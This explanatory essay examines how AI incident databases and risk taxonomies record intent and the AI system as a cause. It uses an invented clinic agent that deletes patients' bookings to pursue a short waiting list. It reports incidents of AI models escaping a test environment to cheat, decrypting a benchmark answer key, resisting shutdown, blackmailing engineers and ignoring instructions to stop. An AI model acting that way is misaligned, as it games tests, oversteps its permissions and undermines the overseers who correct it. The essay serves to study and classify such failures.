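# How AI incident and risk taxonomies record intent and the AI system as a cause

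## What an incident code records, and when a category for misaligned AI is usable

An AI incident is an event involving harm linked to an AI system. A discriminatory algorithm helped Dutch authorities falsely accuse families of childcare benefits fraud. A social network's translation software turned "good morning" into "attack them", and police arrested the user who had posted the greeting. Both cases are in the AI Incident Database, a public collection. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) presents it as a counterpart to the airline industry's databases of accidents and near-accidents. The paper applies aviation's reasoning that people who can look up an old failure are less likely to repeat it.

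A record in such a database consists of reports, an entry and coded fields. The reports are mostly news articles. The entry groups all the reports on one event under one number; incident 3, for example, joined 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. A code is the value that a coder, who may be a person or a language model, gives to an incident in one field of a scheme, such as "transport" in a field for the sector. McGregor regarded some metadata (title, source, author, dates) as objective and called classifications subjective, which would include a code for the cause of an incident. He noted that people disagree about how far technology and human factors were each to blame in the Boeing case. A causal code therefore records one coder's judgement, based on what reporters wrote about the event.

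McGregor had four kinds of user in mind: product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers, who could filter past incidents by code and see what went wrong for others. Journalists and statisticians mostly use the totals. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, drew on the database for the claim that incident reports rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* charts the same source with a warning that the true number is probably higher. Policy researchers work with codes directly. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced that researchers had mapped over 1,000 governance documents to a set of taxonomies, one of them a taxonomy of AI risks. (CSET is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.)

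### Events, documents and reported events

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as an event with actual harm and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, with more serious grades of each (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). The definitions list the "development, use or malfunction" of a system as possible sources of harm and give coders no finer categories of cause. An expert group and government delegates worked on the wording for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, so that regulators in different countries would have common terms and could still choose how much to cover. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from public sources.

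The MIT AI Risk Repository contains 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks (Slattery and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). Its home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records the entity behind a risk, intent and timing. The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains, one of which covers AI systems that pursue their own goals. Under the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), coders classify each risk as the source document presents it, without further interpretation. A large count in a category therefore shows that many authors have written about a danger, but not how often it has occurred.

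The AI Incident Database, the third body of work, holds reported events and is maintained by human editors. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives a total of more than 750 incidents with over 3,000 reports. By the end of July 2026, the incident numbering had reached 1618 (Atherton, 2026). The editors do not impose one scheme of causes. Outside groups contribute schemes and are responsible for them, and the database's *List of taxonomies* now shows three in use: CSETv1, which centres on harm; Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), which centres on technical causes; and the MIT classification, which was built for passages in documents but is applied here to events. In 2024, only 214 incidents had CSET codes and 188 had GMF codes.

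### Three questions about cause

Asking what caused an incident combines three questions: what produced the harm (a person's act, the AI system's output, a broken sensor), whether anyone intended the outcome, and who intended it. A scheme can have fields for the first two and none for the third, and the omission is easy to miss.

In an invented example, a clinic lets an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as write text, manage its appointment book. The agent deletes the bookings of forty patients, and several miss treatment. In one version, a clerk with a grudge told the agent to do it. In a second version, nobody gave the order, but the vendor had trained the agent on a score that rose as the waiting list got shorter, and the agent noted in its log that deleting the patients who had waited longest was the quickest way to shorten the list. A coder with one field for what produced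 the harm and another for whether the outcome was intended could enter "AI system" and "intended" for both versions, giving the clerk's sabotage and the agent's own conduct the same codes.

Some coders would enter "human" for the clerk's version, which would distinguish the two versions. But they would be using the cause field to record the aim, and a colleague who took the field literally would not do the same.

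Here, "aim" means an outcome that the system's actions steer toward. It implies nothing about consciousness or feeling. The clinic provides an example of each of the four most important terms.

Misaligned goal pursuit occurs when a system pursues a goal that its developers, deployers and users did not want, as when the agent deletes patients because it has come to pursue a short list. Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause, as when the clerk orders the deletion. A July 2026 entry in the OECD monitor describes a real case, in which fraudulent advertisements imitated an actress's voice and image to sell false medical cures. A capability error is harm that occurs because the system was not able or reliable enough to do what people asked. For example, the agent is told to move forty patients to 03/04, meaning 3 April, but books them for 4 March, which has already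 passed. A product bug is a fault in the ordinary software around the model that causes damage whatever the model's output. For example, the agent issues the right commands, but a defective synchronisation script then wipes the calendar.

| Clinic case | What produced the harm | Did anyone aim at it? | Whose aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goal pursuit | The agent's action | Yes | The agent's alone |
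| Misuse | The agent's action, on the clerk's order | Yes | The clerk's |
| Capability error | The agent's action | No | Nobody's |
| Product bug | The script | No | Nobody's |

The hardest distinction to make is between misaligned goal pursuit and capability error. Without the revealing line in the log, the same forty deletions could have come from an agent that misread an instruction to clear out old entries.

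### How Google DeepMind divides the risks

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), published by Google DeepMind researchers in April 2025, makes a related division. It sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, largely by who intends the harm or knows of it. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the "AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer." A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm when the system did not know that it would lead to consequences the developer did not intend. The paper's example is an agent running a power grid that burns out a line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, where changing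 any single one would not have prevented the harm.

The definition of misalignment depends almost entirely on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues interpret very broadly. In their fuller account, a system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words; it is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect it. Reasons that lie in the surroundings do not count, so an assistant that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake but is not misaligned.

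Their first example of misalignment is a loan-scoring model that rejects applicants from a minority group because of a learned statistical bias, though few people would say that such a model pursues a goal. Shah and colleagues' definition of deceptive alignment is much narrower. It requires a system to pursue a long-term goal that it knows its makers do not want, and to deliberately disempower humans to reach it. Misaligned goal pursuit falls between the two. It includes the clinic's agent, which has no long-term plan to disempower humans, but not the loan model.

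The wide sense of "knowingly" also makes misalignment harder to distinguish from mistakes. If the agent misread 03/04 because American dates dominated its training data, the cause would be a factor inside the system that the designers would not endorse, so on a strict reading the error would count as misalignment. Yet Shah and colleagues classify a very similar case as a mistake, in which an AI system failed to recognise sarcasm and passed on a suggestion to add glue to pizza as serious advice. One could argue that the missing context in that case lay outside the system, but a coder would have to make that argument to treat the two cases differently.

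The division also leaves out some cases. On the makers' side, it includes only the developer's intent, so if a developer builds a tool to defraud people, the harm matches that intent and is neither misuse nor misalignment as defined. The division has no place for the defective script either. Shah and colleagues state that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and group risks by the remedies that would work against them. If a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), they would apply the remedies for both areas. A coder who has to enter one value in one field needs a rule for that case, which the division was not meant to supply.

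### Four tests for a usable category

A category for misaligned goal pursuit is usable if it passes four tests. The admission test is whether the scheme can include the case. The separation test is whether the category distinguishes the case from capability errors, misuse and bugs. The evidence test is whether a coder can apply the category using what reports contain. The agreement test is whether two coders give the case the same code.

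An event must fall within a scheme's scope before a coder can categorize it. If a scheme covers only events with actual harm, and the clinic's night nurse notices the deletions and restores the bookings in time, the case may never reach a coder. A scheme can also exclude events by kind. GMF coders label technical failures, but Paeth and colleagues point out that the database also holds incidents in which the AI system caused harm without failing, such as malicious deepfakes. An empty category may mean that no such cases occurred or that the scheme excluded them, and readers cannot tell which from the count alone.

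Separating misuse, misalignment and mistakes matters because their remedies differ. For misuse, Shah and colleagues propose keeping bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. For misalignment, they propose better oversight in training and monitoring afterwards, and for mistakes, ordinary safety engineering such as testing and staged release. An engineer who looks up past cases of misaligned agents will draw the wrong lessons if the list also includes agents that misread a date by mistake.

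The evidence test is the hardest to pass, at least for events that the public learns about from the news. All four clinic cases look the same to the patients, who arrive and have no appointment. The evidence that distinguishes the cases is in the agent's log, the vendor's training set-up and the clerk's messages. Paeth and colleagues, who work from public sources, report that editors often lack such facts. Some of these facts exist but are out of the editors' reach. Others cannot be recovered because the operator kept too few logs or someone destroyed them, so even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. The link between the system and the harm is also uncertain, because it depends on a claim about what would have happened without the system.

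GMF has a procedure that lets coders infer what the reports leave out. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) has the annotator read the system's goal from the reports, then infer the likely technology, and from that the likely cause of failure, using general technical knowledge and incidents that others have already labelled. Each label is marked as known or only potential. This is a sensible way to handle thin reports on familiar failures, but it probably works against a new category. If hardly any past incidents are labelled as misaligned goal pursuit, an annotator guided by them will tend to choose a more common cause.

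*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy for AI security incidents and reports a small test of how consistently coders apply it. Three of the researchers tagged the same five incidents and compared their tags using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags that coders share divided by the number that any of them used. The index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71, and ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was around 0.55. Five incidents is a very small sample, and the coders had helped to design the taxonomy, so people new to it would probably agree less. CSET's developers repeatedly revised the definitions, examples and procedures of their own scheme, and according to Paeth and colleagues this reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it.

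An agreement figure for a whole scheme can also hide poor agreement on one rare category. Suppose two coders review the same 1,000 incidents, and each gives the code for misaligned goal pursuit to ten of them, with only two in common. They agree on 984 incidents, or 98.4%, but on only two of the eighteen that at least one of them marked, a Jaccard index of 0.11. The Jaccard index is the more informative figure for a category this rare.

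## Deciding whether an event counts and what part the AI system played

For the OECD, admission depends on harm, whether actual or plausible. In the definition that Perset and Aranda give, the harm can come from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, and the system may lead to it "directly or indirectly". An event, or a series of events, is an AI incident if at least one of four harms results:

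- harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation

The OECD's scale runs from hazards to disasters, and the clinic's deleted appointments could fall anywhere on it.

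| OECD term | Condition | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | One of the four harms could plausibly follow | The night nurse restores the bookings in time |
| Serious AI hazard | A serious incident or a disaster could plausibly follow | The nurse restores them in time, but some were for dialysis |
| AI incident | One of the four harms occurs | Patients miss treatment and get worse |
| Serious AI incident | Someone dies, or one of the harms is serious (for infrastructure, also irreversible) | A patient dies |
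| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope | The same agent empties the calendars of every hospital in a region |

The agent behaves the same way in the first four rows, and only the consequences differ. Perset and Aranda explicitly count near misses as hazards. They also accept that harm can occur before a system is in wide use, for example when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. Each jurisdiction decides what counts as serious.

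### Where a competent system with an unwanted goal would fall

The clinic's agent had come to pursue a short waiting list, and it carried out the deletions competently. What happened can be described differently under each of the three words in the OECD's definition, "development", "use" and "malfunction".

"Development" fits because the vendor's choice of score led indirectly to the deletions, but it fits many other cases too. OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a post about incident reporting, gives the example of a healthcare system that favoured White patients over Black patients because it tied the need for care to its cost. Judging by that description, the system worked as built and nobody wanted the result. A coder could trace that case, the clinic's deletions and a model's misreading of dates to development.

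"Use" also fits, since the clinic was using the agent at the time. Perset and Aranda extend the word to uses outside a system's intended purpose and to intentional or unintentional misuse, so it covers the clerk who orders the deletions. It also covers the fraud that opens the OECD's post, in which scammers used deepfake videos of Brad Pitt to take 830,000 euros from a woman.

Most readers would use the word "malfunction", which Perset and Aranda do not define. In the ordinary engineering sense, a machine malfunctions when it stops working as built. The clinic's agent did not malfunction in this sense, because its training rewarded short lists and it produced one, so the engineering sense leaves out misaligned goal pursuit. In a looser sense, a system malfunctions whenever it does something that nobody wanted. This covers the agent's conduct, but it also covers the misread date, so it does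 not separate misaligned goal pursuit from capability errors.

None of this matters much for the admission test, because the three words are alternatives. A coder who doubts that the agent malfunctioned can still admit the case as a result of its development or use. The phrase "directly or indirectly" also sets no minimum for the system's contribution. But a definition this broad doesn't help with the separation test. Perset and Aranda planned finer taxonomies as a further step, though only for the dimensions of harm. They list eleven of these, from type and severity to reversibility and timeframe, and none concerns cause or intent.

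The OECD already has some of the vocabulary for a finer distinction. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, describes a machine-based system that works out how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The clinic's agent had the explicit objective of managing the appointment book, and a short waiting list could reasonably be called an implicit one. The definitions of incident and hazard do not mention objectives. A field based on the phrase could record whether the harm served one of the system's objectives and whether anyone had wanted the system to have that objective.

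### The OECD's reporting framework

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out what an incident report should contain. They gathered 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's classification of AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal for product recalls and its incident monitor. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added nineteen to fill gaps. Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: the title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Of the several criteria that concern cause, autonomy or intent, only the AI system's relation to the incident is mandatory.

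| Criterion | Form of answer | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| 3. How the AI system relates to the incident | One or more of six links, or "other", with text | Yes |
| 13. Use of the system in an unintended or wrongful way | Checkbox with short text | No |
| 21. Link to the training data | Checkbox with short text | No |
| 22. Link to the AI model | Checkbox with short text | No |
| 24. Link to the interaction of several AI systems | Checkbox with short text | No |
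| 25. Task of the system | List of task types | No |
| 26. Maximum autonomy of the system | Four levels, or "other" | No |

Criterion 3 is the closest the OECD comes to a code for cause. Perset and colleagues divide the possible links into direct and indirect. The direct links are "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "failure to act", as when a fraud detector misses suspicious transactions. The indirect links are "overreliance and intentional misuse", "human error" and "failure to comply with legal frameworks".

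The clinic's agent fits these values badly. "Direct cause" fits less well than its name suggests, because its description covers systems that are the primary reason for the incident due to "a malfunction or erroneous output". The example is a self-driving car that misinterprets road signals and crashes, which is a capability error. Pairing the description with this example suggests that Perset and colleagues meant "malfunction" in the narrow sense.

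"Human error" includes a subtype for developers, in which the AI system may function as intended but mistakes in its development lead to unintended outcomes. This subtype fits the agent fairly well. A coder who chose it would record the agent's pursuit of a short list as an indirect link and a human mistake. That choice is defensible, since a person picked the training score. But the framework's example is a data scientist who trains a model on flawed data and gets wrong predictions, so the code would again group misaligned goal pursuit with capability error.

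Misuse has a similar problem because "Overreliance and intentional misuse" is a single value. Its examples are a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggestion and an operator who uses facial recognition on people without their consent, so a count of this value would mix mistaken trust with deliberate harm. Criterion 13 could help distinguish them, but it is optional, and "unintended" there describes how people used the system.

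The autonomy levels run from support for a human decision to action with no human in the loop, but they do not show whose aim an action served. If the clinic lets the agent act unsupervised, its autonomy level is the same whether the clerk ordered the deletions or the agent decided on them itself. The task types include "goal-driven organisation", but this is a label for a kind of work, and no criterion covers the particular objective the system pursued.

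Submitters can select several links and explain each in their own words, so a careful report could still give a full account of the event. But that account would be in free text, which a search by code would miss.

The framework has an advantage on the evidence test over databases that depend on news. Submitters state their relation to the incident, and one option is that they work for the organisation that developed or provided the system, in which case they might have the agent's log. Perset and colleagues also suggest that authorities may want further guidelines for obtaining information about causes from actors with "privileged access", and they allow other reporting interfaces to make more criteria mandatory. The advantage is mostly potential so far, because the OECD's methodology page describes open submission under the framework as still in development, and the monitor continues to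 rely on news articles.

### How the monitor assigns codes automatically

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models as coders. According to the OECD, the process has worked as follows since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The monitor retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags.
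2. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incident, hazard or unrelated, using a summary of each event.
3. The models then label the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them. If GPT-4o calls an event an incident but two of its three articles describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
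4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary, type of harm, severity and other fields from three articles, which the system selects by the ranking of their outlets.
5. The system compares the new event with the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belong together.

The published method includes no human check of the result. The OECD does not verify the articles, and a notice on the entries warns readers not to report them as its official views. The system writes the summary and fills in the fields when it adds an event, so facts that emerge weeks later will probably not change them.

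The general listing of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contains about 19,400 entries and shows how broadly the word "plausibly" can be interpreted. The hazards include a bank's forecast that AI could displace 24 million jobs and a speech in which the Pope warned about military AI. An entry on the software company SAP is coded as an incident, although the company was only considering layoffs, according to the monitor's own summary. The generated explanation treated the job losses as harm that had already occurred. The coder is at fault here, because the definition would not support that code.

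An entry can name a cause in its summary and in this explanation, which appears under the question why the monitor chose its label. The explanations are a good test of what "malfunction" means in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke out of their restricted environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on a cybersecurity test. That is highly competent conduct. The monitor has at least three entries on it:

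- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, attributes the attack to the system's "malfunction during testing".
- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July, has "malfunction and unauthorized use".
- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated 28 July, has "malfunction or misuse".

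The duplicates probably arose because the system adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. They also happen to allow a check on consistency, because the process produced three accounts of the cause from different articles about the same event. The last account leaves open whether a person was to blame, which a reader interested in misaligned systems would want to know.

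The wording varies just as much in other cases. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), on security breaches by Claude models during cybersecurity evaluations, refers to a malfunction "due to misconfiguration of test environments", although people set up those environments. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) concerns a model that recognised a test and decrypted its answers without human direction. Its explanation refers to "a misuse of the system" but describes no person misusing it.

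The monitor's models thus use "malfunction" loosely, for conduct that nobody wanted, and sometimes use "misuse" for the same thing. The monitor doesn't record these labels in a field that users could filter. The 21 July entry has fields for AI principles, industries, affected stakeholders, harm types, severity, business function and task. It has no field for autonomy, intent or the link between system and incident, although the framework makes the last of these mandatory.

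### Admission to the AI Incident Database

Perset and colleagues describe the AI Incident Database as an index of "harms or near harms realised by the deployment of artificial intelligence systems". Under this description a near harm can be an incident, whereas the OECD would call it a hazard. "Deployment" is also narrower than the OECD's "development, use or malfunction" because, read strictly, it excludes everything that happens before a system goes into service.

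The rule does not require a system to fail, so competent conduct that nobody wanted can count as well as errors. For example, Incident 1542 concerns an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails even though she had told it to stop. An attempt is enough for an event to count. The word "reportedly" in the incident's title also indicates that the editors admit incidents based on others' allegations.

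The AI Incident Database's editors do not appear to read "deployment" strictly. They list the Hugging Face break-in as incident 1604, with twelve reports, although the models were in an internal evaluation. According to the entry, the models found a vulnerability in a proxy for software packages, went beyond the test's network boundaries and reached Hugging Face's production systems. The developer had not released the models into that setting, but the break-in harmed an outside company.

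### CSET's four elements of harm

CSET's rule is more exact. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements before anything counts as AI harm:

1. an entity that experienced
2. a harm event or harm issue
3. with a direct link to a consequence of the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

In a harm event, harm definitely occurred, while in a harm issue it did not but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. CSETv1, the version of this scheme for the AI Incident Database, adds a category for near misses. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the three categories with a self-driving car that runs a red light because of the angle of the sun. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps aside at the last second, it is a near miss. If the crossing is empty, the failure is still a harm issue, because the same fault could injure someone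 later.

The direct link is a counterfactual test. The AI system need not be the sole cause, but the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. Hoffmann and Frase exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit a wall after staff failed to apply the brakes following maintenance, because the train's AI functions did not contribute to it. They include the fatal Uber collision in Arizona in 2018, where the car's model had trouble recognising a jaywalker as a pedestrian. The test would also exclude the clinic's product bug if the defective script would have wiped the calendar whatever the agent did, though the OECD's "directly or indirectly" wording might include such a bug.

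Hoffmann and Frase's third element, the link between the AI system and the harm, covers misuse, operating mistakes, and harm from systems that work as expected and are used as intended. Harm caused by a competent agent with an unwanted goal easily meets this requirement, and no one has to decide whether the agent malfunctioned. But Hoffmann and Frase deliberately leave open how the system was involved, so they use the link only to separate AI harm from other harm, not to distinguish misaligned goal pursuit from misuse.

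CSET's stricter definition of AI harm excludes many of the incidents that the database's editors admit. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show that 19 of the 35 incidents CSET has coded in arts, entertainment and recreation meet the definition, as do 14 of the 16 in law enforcement. Two annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review, a safeguard that the OECD's monitor lacks.

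### Unwanted behaviour found in a test

The three rules differ most in how they treat tests. Tests are also very important for identifying misaligned goal pursuit, because a developer who runs a test can keep the logs that a coder needs to tell an unwanted goal from an error.

| Admission rule | Found in a test, nobody harmed | Began in a test, harmed outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI hazard, if an incident could plausibly follow | AI incident |
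| AI Incident Database | Doubtful, since the system is not in service | Admitted in the case of incident 1604 |
| CSETv1 | Harm issue, if a coder can identify who was at risk | Harm event, with the type of test in separate fields |

The OECD's monitor follows the definition. Researchers reported in 2025 that models had bypassed shutdown commands and that Claude Opus 4 had made blackmail threats against engineers. The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) codes these experiments as a hazard that arose from "use and malfunction", because no direct harm had yet occurred. The OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) gives the same label to research findings on deception. The cases therefore stay in the collection, but in the same category as the Pope's speech. A researcher who wanted only cases of observed conduct would have to read the entries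 one by one.

The AI Incident Database includes a HuffPost article about the blackmail test, *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025). Under a rule based on deployment, such a test would probably not count as an incident. One reason to exclude these tests is that testers often set up situations to provoke bad conduct, so a count that included every such finding would rise with the number of tests, whether or not systems were getting more dangerous. But excluding them would remove some of the database's best-documented examples. Hoffmann and Frase already expect the database to underrepresent what happens before deployment, because developers rarely publish information about how they build their systems.

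In the general CSET framework, problems that developers find in training or testing are harm issues. Hoffmann and Frase's example is "snow-blindness", the tendency of self-driving cars to lose track of lanes and obstacles in bad weather. CSETv1 is stricter. For tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, it requires a specific and potentially identifiable entity, which is hard to point to in a laboratory test with no real victim. For intangible harm, a group with some shared characteristic is enough, but CSETv1 tracks only harmful content, discrimination, and violations of rights or democratic norms. A blackmail attempt that threatens no actual person does not clearly fit any of these categories.

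Unlike the other two, CSETv1 includes questions about the circumstances of the event. Annotators record whether the system was already on sale or in use, and whether the event was a test or demonstration. Four questions cover tests by producers (including developers and researchers) and by users, each in controlled or operational conditions. Controlled conditions include an isolated computer system, a regulatory sandbox or a test track. Operational conditions resemble those of real use. With these codes, analysts can include test findings when they study how systems behave and exclude them when they count harm to the public.

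The questions don't account for tests that reach systems their designers meant to keep out of reach. OpenAI's models started in a restricted environment but reached another company's production systems. The people who ran Anthropic's evaluations thought the conditions were controlled, but the misconfiguration gave the models access to the real systems of three organisations. An annotator could reasonably mark either event as a test in controlled conditions, based on the plan, or in operational conditions, based on what happened. CSETv1 would need a rule for such cases. The timing field of the MIT causal taxonomy raises a similar difficulty because its codes depend on what counts as deployment.

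## Coding entity, intent and timing in the MIT causal taxonomy

Coders using the MIT causal taxonomy give each risk one value for entity, one for intent and one for timing. Each field has two specific values and a third called "Other". The definitions and examples below come from the 2025 version of the paper by Slattery and colleagues, who built the taxonomy.

| Field | Value | Definition | Example |
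|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | "caused by a decision or action made by humans" | Choosing poor training data |
| Entity | AI | "caused by a decision or action made by an AI system" | Generating harmful content |
| Entity | Other | Some other cause, or an ambiguous one | A complex software toolchain that could expose a model to threats |
| Intent | Intentional | "due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" | An AI that people program to deceive |
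| Intent | Unintentional | "due to an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" | Bias that develops from incomplete training data |
| Intent | Other | The document does not make the intent clear | External tools that raise privacy issues |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | "before the AI is deployed" | Vulnerabilities from coding errors |
| Timing | Post-deployment | "after the AI model has been trained and deployed" | People misusing the system |
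| Timing | Other | The document gives no clear time | The energy that generative models consume |

In the 2026 article, Slattery and colleagues extend "Other" for entity to include risks that arise from human-AI interaction, and "Other" for timing to include risks that span both phases. The home page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative has the older wording, so two coders could use different definitions of the same value.

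Slattery and colleagues code risks, which they define, following the Society for Risk Analysis, as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. A typical entry is a category from a published framework, such as "privacy risks", with its original description.

### How coders choose a value

One reviewer copied each risk from its source document, and another coded it, consulting the rest of the team on some cases. Reviewers coded each risk as its document presented it, so for entity they recorded the main cause that the document gave.

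This keeps coders from replacing a writer's account with their own theory, but it makes the code depend on phrasing. Slattery and colleagues concede that this happens with bias and discrimination, where writers may hold developers ultimately responsible but a phrase like "the model generates" leads to the code "AI". The repository attributes 70% of its unfair discrimination risks to AI and 15% to humans, and phrasing probably explains some of that gap.

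When a risk fits more than one value in a field, the coder enters "Other". For example, the paper describes an AI system that might infringe people's privacy, on purpose or by accident, through the data it collects and the conclusions it draws. "Other" therefore includes both documents that are too vague to code and documents that clearly name two causes. In the 2025 version, it accounts for 20% of the entity codes, 31% of the intent codes and 25% of the timing codes. In the domain taxonomy, coders pick the single most relevant category when a risk fits more than one.

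For entity, the instruction to find the main cause can conflict with the rule for cases where several values apply. Suppose a short news item reports that an AI agent deleted forty bookings at a clinic, and the coder enters "AI". A long investigation of the same event also describes the vendor's choice of training score, which is a human decision. The coder must then either rank the two causes or enter "Other", so the more detailed report could end up with the less informative code.

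### Whose goal the intent field records

Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome "from pursuing a goal", without specifying whose goal. Elsewhere in the paper, they write of "an entity pursuing a goal", but an entity can be a human or an AI system, so the goal could belong to either.

The MIT paper's example of an intentional risk is an AI that is "intentionally programmed to act deceptively or to exhibit bias". The intention is the programmers', and the paper lists malicious design among the human causes, so the natural code is "Human, intentional". But a document could describe the same risk as an AI system that deceives its users, and a coder who followed that wording would enter "AI, intentional". If the document mentioned both the programming and the deception, "Other" would also be defensible.

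The definition does not specify whose goal counts, so two coders can correctly code the clinic agent's deletions differently. The vendor wanted shorter waiting lists and did not expect deletions, so a coder who considers the vendor's goal would choose "Unintentional". The code is "Intentional" if the coder considers the agent's own goal, because the agent's log showed that the deletions were an expected outcome of pursuing it.

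"Expected" also covers more than "wanted". A clinic manager might know that the agent loses a few bookings after every software update and keep it running because it is cheap. Nobody wants to lose the bookings, but the loss is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a coder who applied the definition literally would call it intentional.

Coders could read the goal as belonging to whichever entity they have chosen, so that "AI, intentional" would mean that the AI system pursued a goal and expected the result. This would settle the vendor's case, but it would not distinguish an agent with its own aim from an agent carrying out the clerk's order, because the second agent also pursues a goal, the one the clerk gave it.

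### From Yampolskiy's pathways to entity and intent

The entity, intent and timing fields come from a 2016 taxonomy by Yampolskiy, which classified the ways an AI system might become dangerous. Slattery and colleagues started from it because it was simple, comprehensive, well defined and highly cited. Their appendix reproduces it and records what they changed.

Yampolskiy combined four causes with two times to give eight pathways. Three of the causes were external to the system. The fourth, "Independently", was internal and covered systems that become dangerous by repeatedly improving themselves (recursive self-improvement). Before coding anything, the MIT team split Yampolskiy's cause variable into two, one for cause and one for intent.

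| Yampolskiy's cause | Pathways (before / after deployment) | First MIT translation |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A / B | External, intentional |
| By mistake | C / D | External, unintentional |
| Environment | E / F | External, environmental |
| Independently | G / H | Internal, unintentional |

At this stage the fields had more values than they have now. A coder could record that a risk had both internal and external causes, as when people program an AI to seek independence and it then starts to improve itself. For intent, coders decided whether the risk occurred through "the intention of the AI system, an external actor, or something else", but the values did not show which of these held the intention.

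Three rounds of revision followed.

1. Three of the researchers coded a set of risks. They found "cause" too broad, since it seemed to take in intent and timing as well, and they noticed that in practice they had mostly been recording the main actor. They renamed the field "actor" and gave it the values AI, human, other and ambiguous. ("Other" was needed for causes like aliens, which one paper mentioned.) They also moved "environmental" out of the intent field, because coders had used it only to show that there was no actor.
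2. Two researchers coded more risks and cut each field to two main values and "Other".
3. Four experts and potential users reviewed the scheme. One argued that "actor" blurred the line between AI agents and AI tools, since people kill people with guns but guns are not actors. The field became "entity". Two coders had also found the definitions of intent underspecified, and the team replaced them with the present ones.

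Coders could not agree on what "cause" covered, but they can usually tell from a text whether to enter a person or the AI system in the new entity field. Separating entity from intent also lets them record an AI system's errors separately from human ones. In Yampolskiy's table, a system that went wrong because of poor training data belonged under "By mistake", along with all other human mistakes. Now a coder can enter "AI, unintentional" if the document describes the error as the system's.

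The revisions also removed some useful distinctions. Yampolskiy had separate rows for danger that people build in on purpose and danger that comes from the system itself, but the present scheme can code both as "AI, intentional". Mixed causes no longer have their own value and fall under "Other", together with the environment and everything ambiguous. Renaming "actor" to "entity" changed little, because the definition still refers to a decision or action by an AI system, and a mere tool does not make decisions.

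The meaning of intent seems to have changed as the taxonomy developed. The first translation coded a system that became dangerous independently as unintentional, presumably because no person intended this. In the finished repository, coders gave "AI, intentional" to 49% of the risks in the own-goals subdomain (AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones) and "AI, unintentional" to only 7%. For these risks, the coders mostly judged intent by the AI system's goal. The written definition doesn't include this rule, and a new coder who reasoned as the team first did would code the same risks as unintentional.

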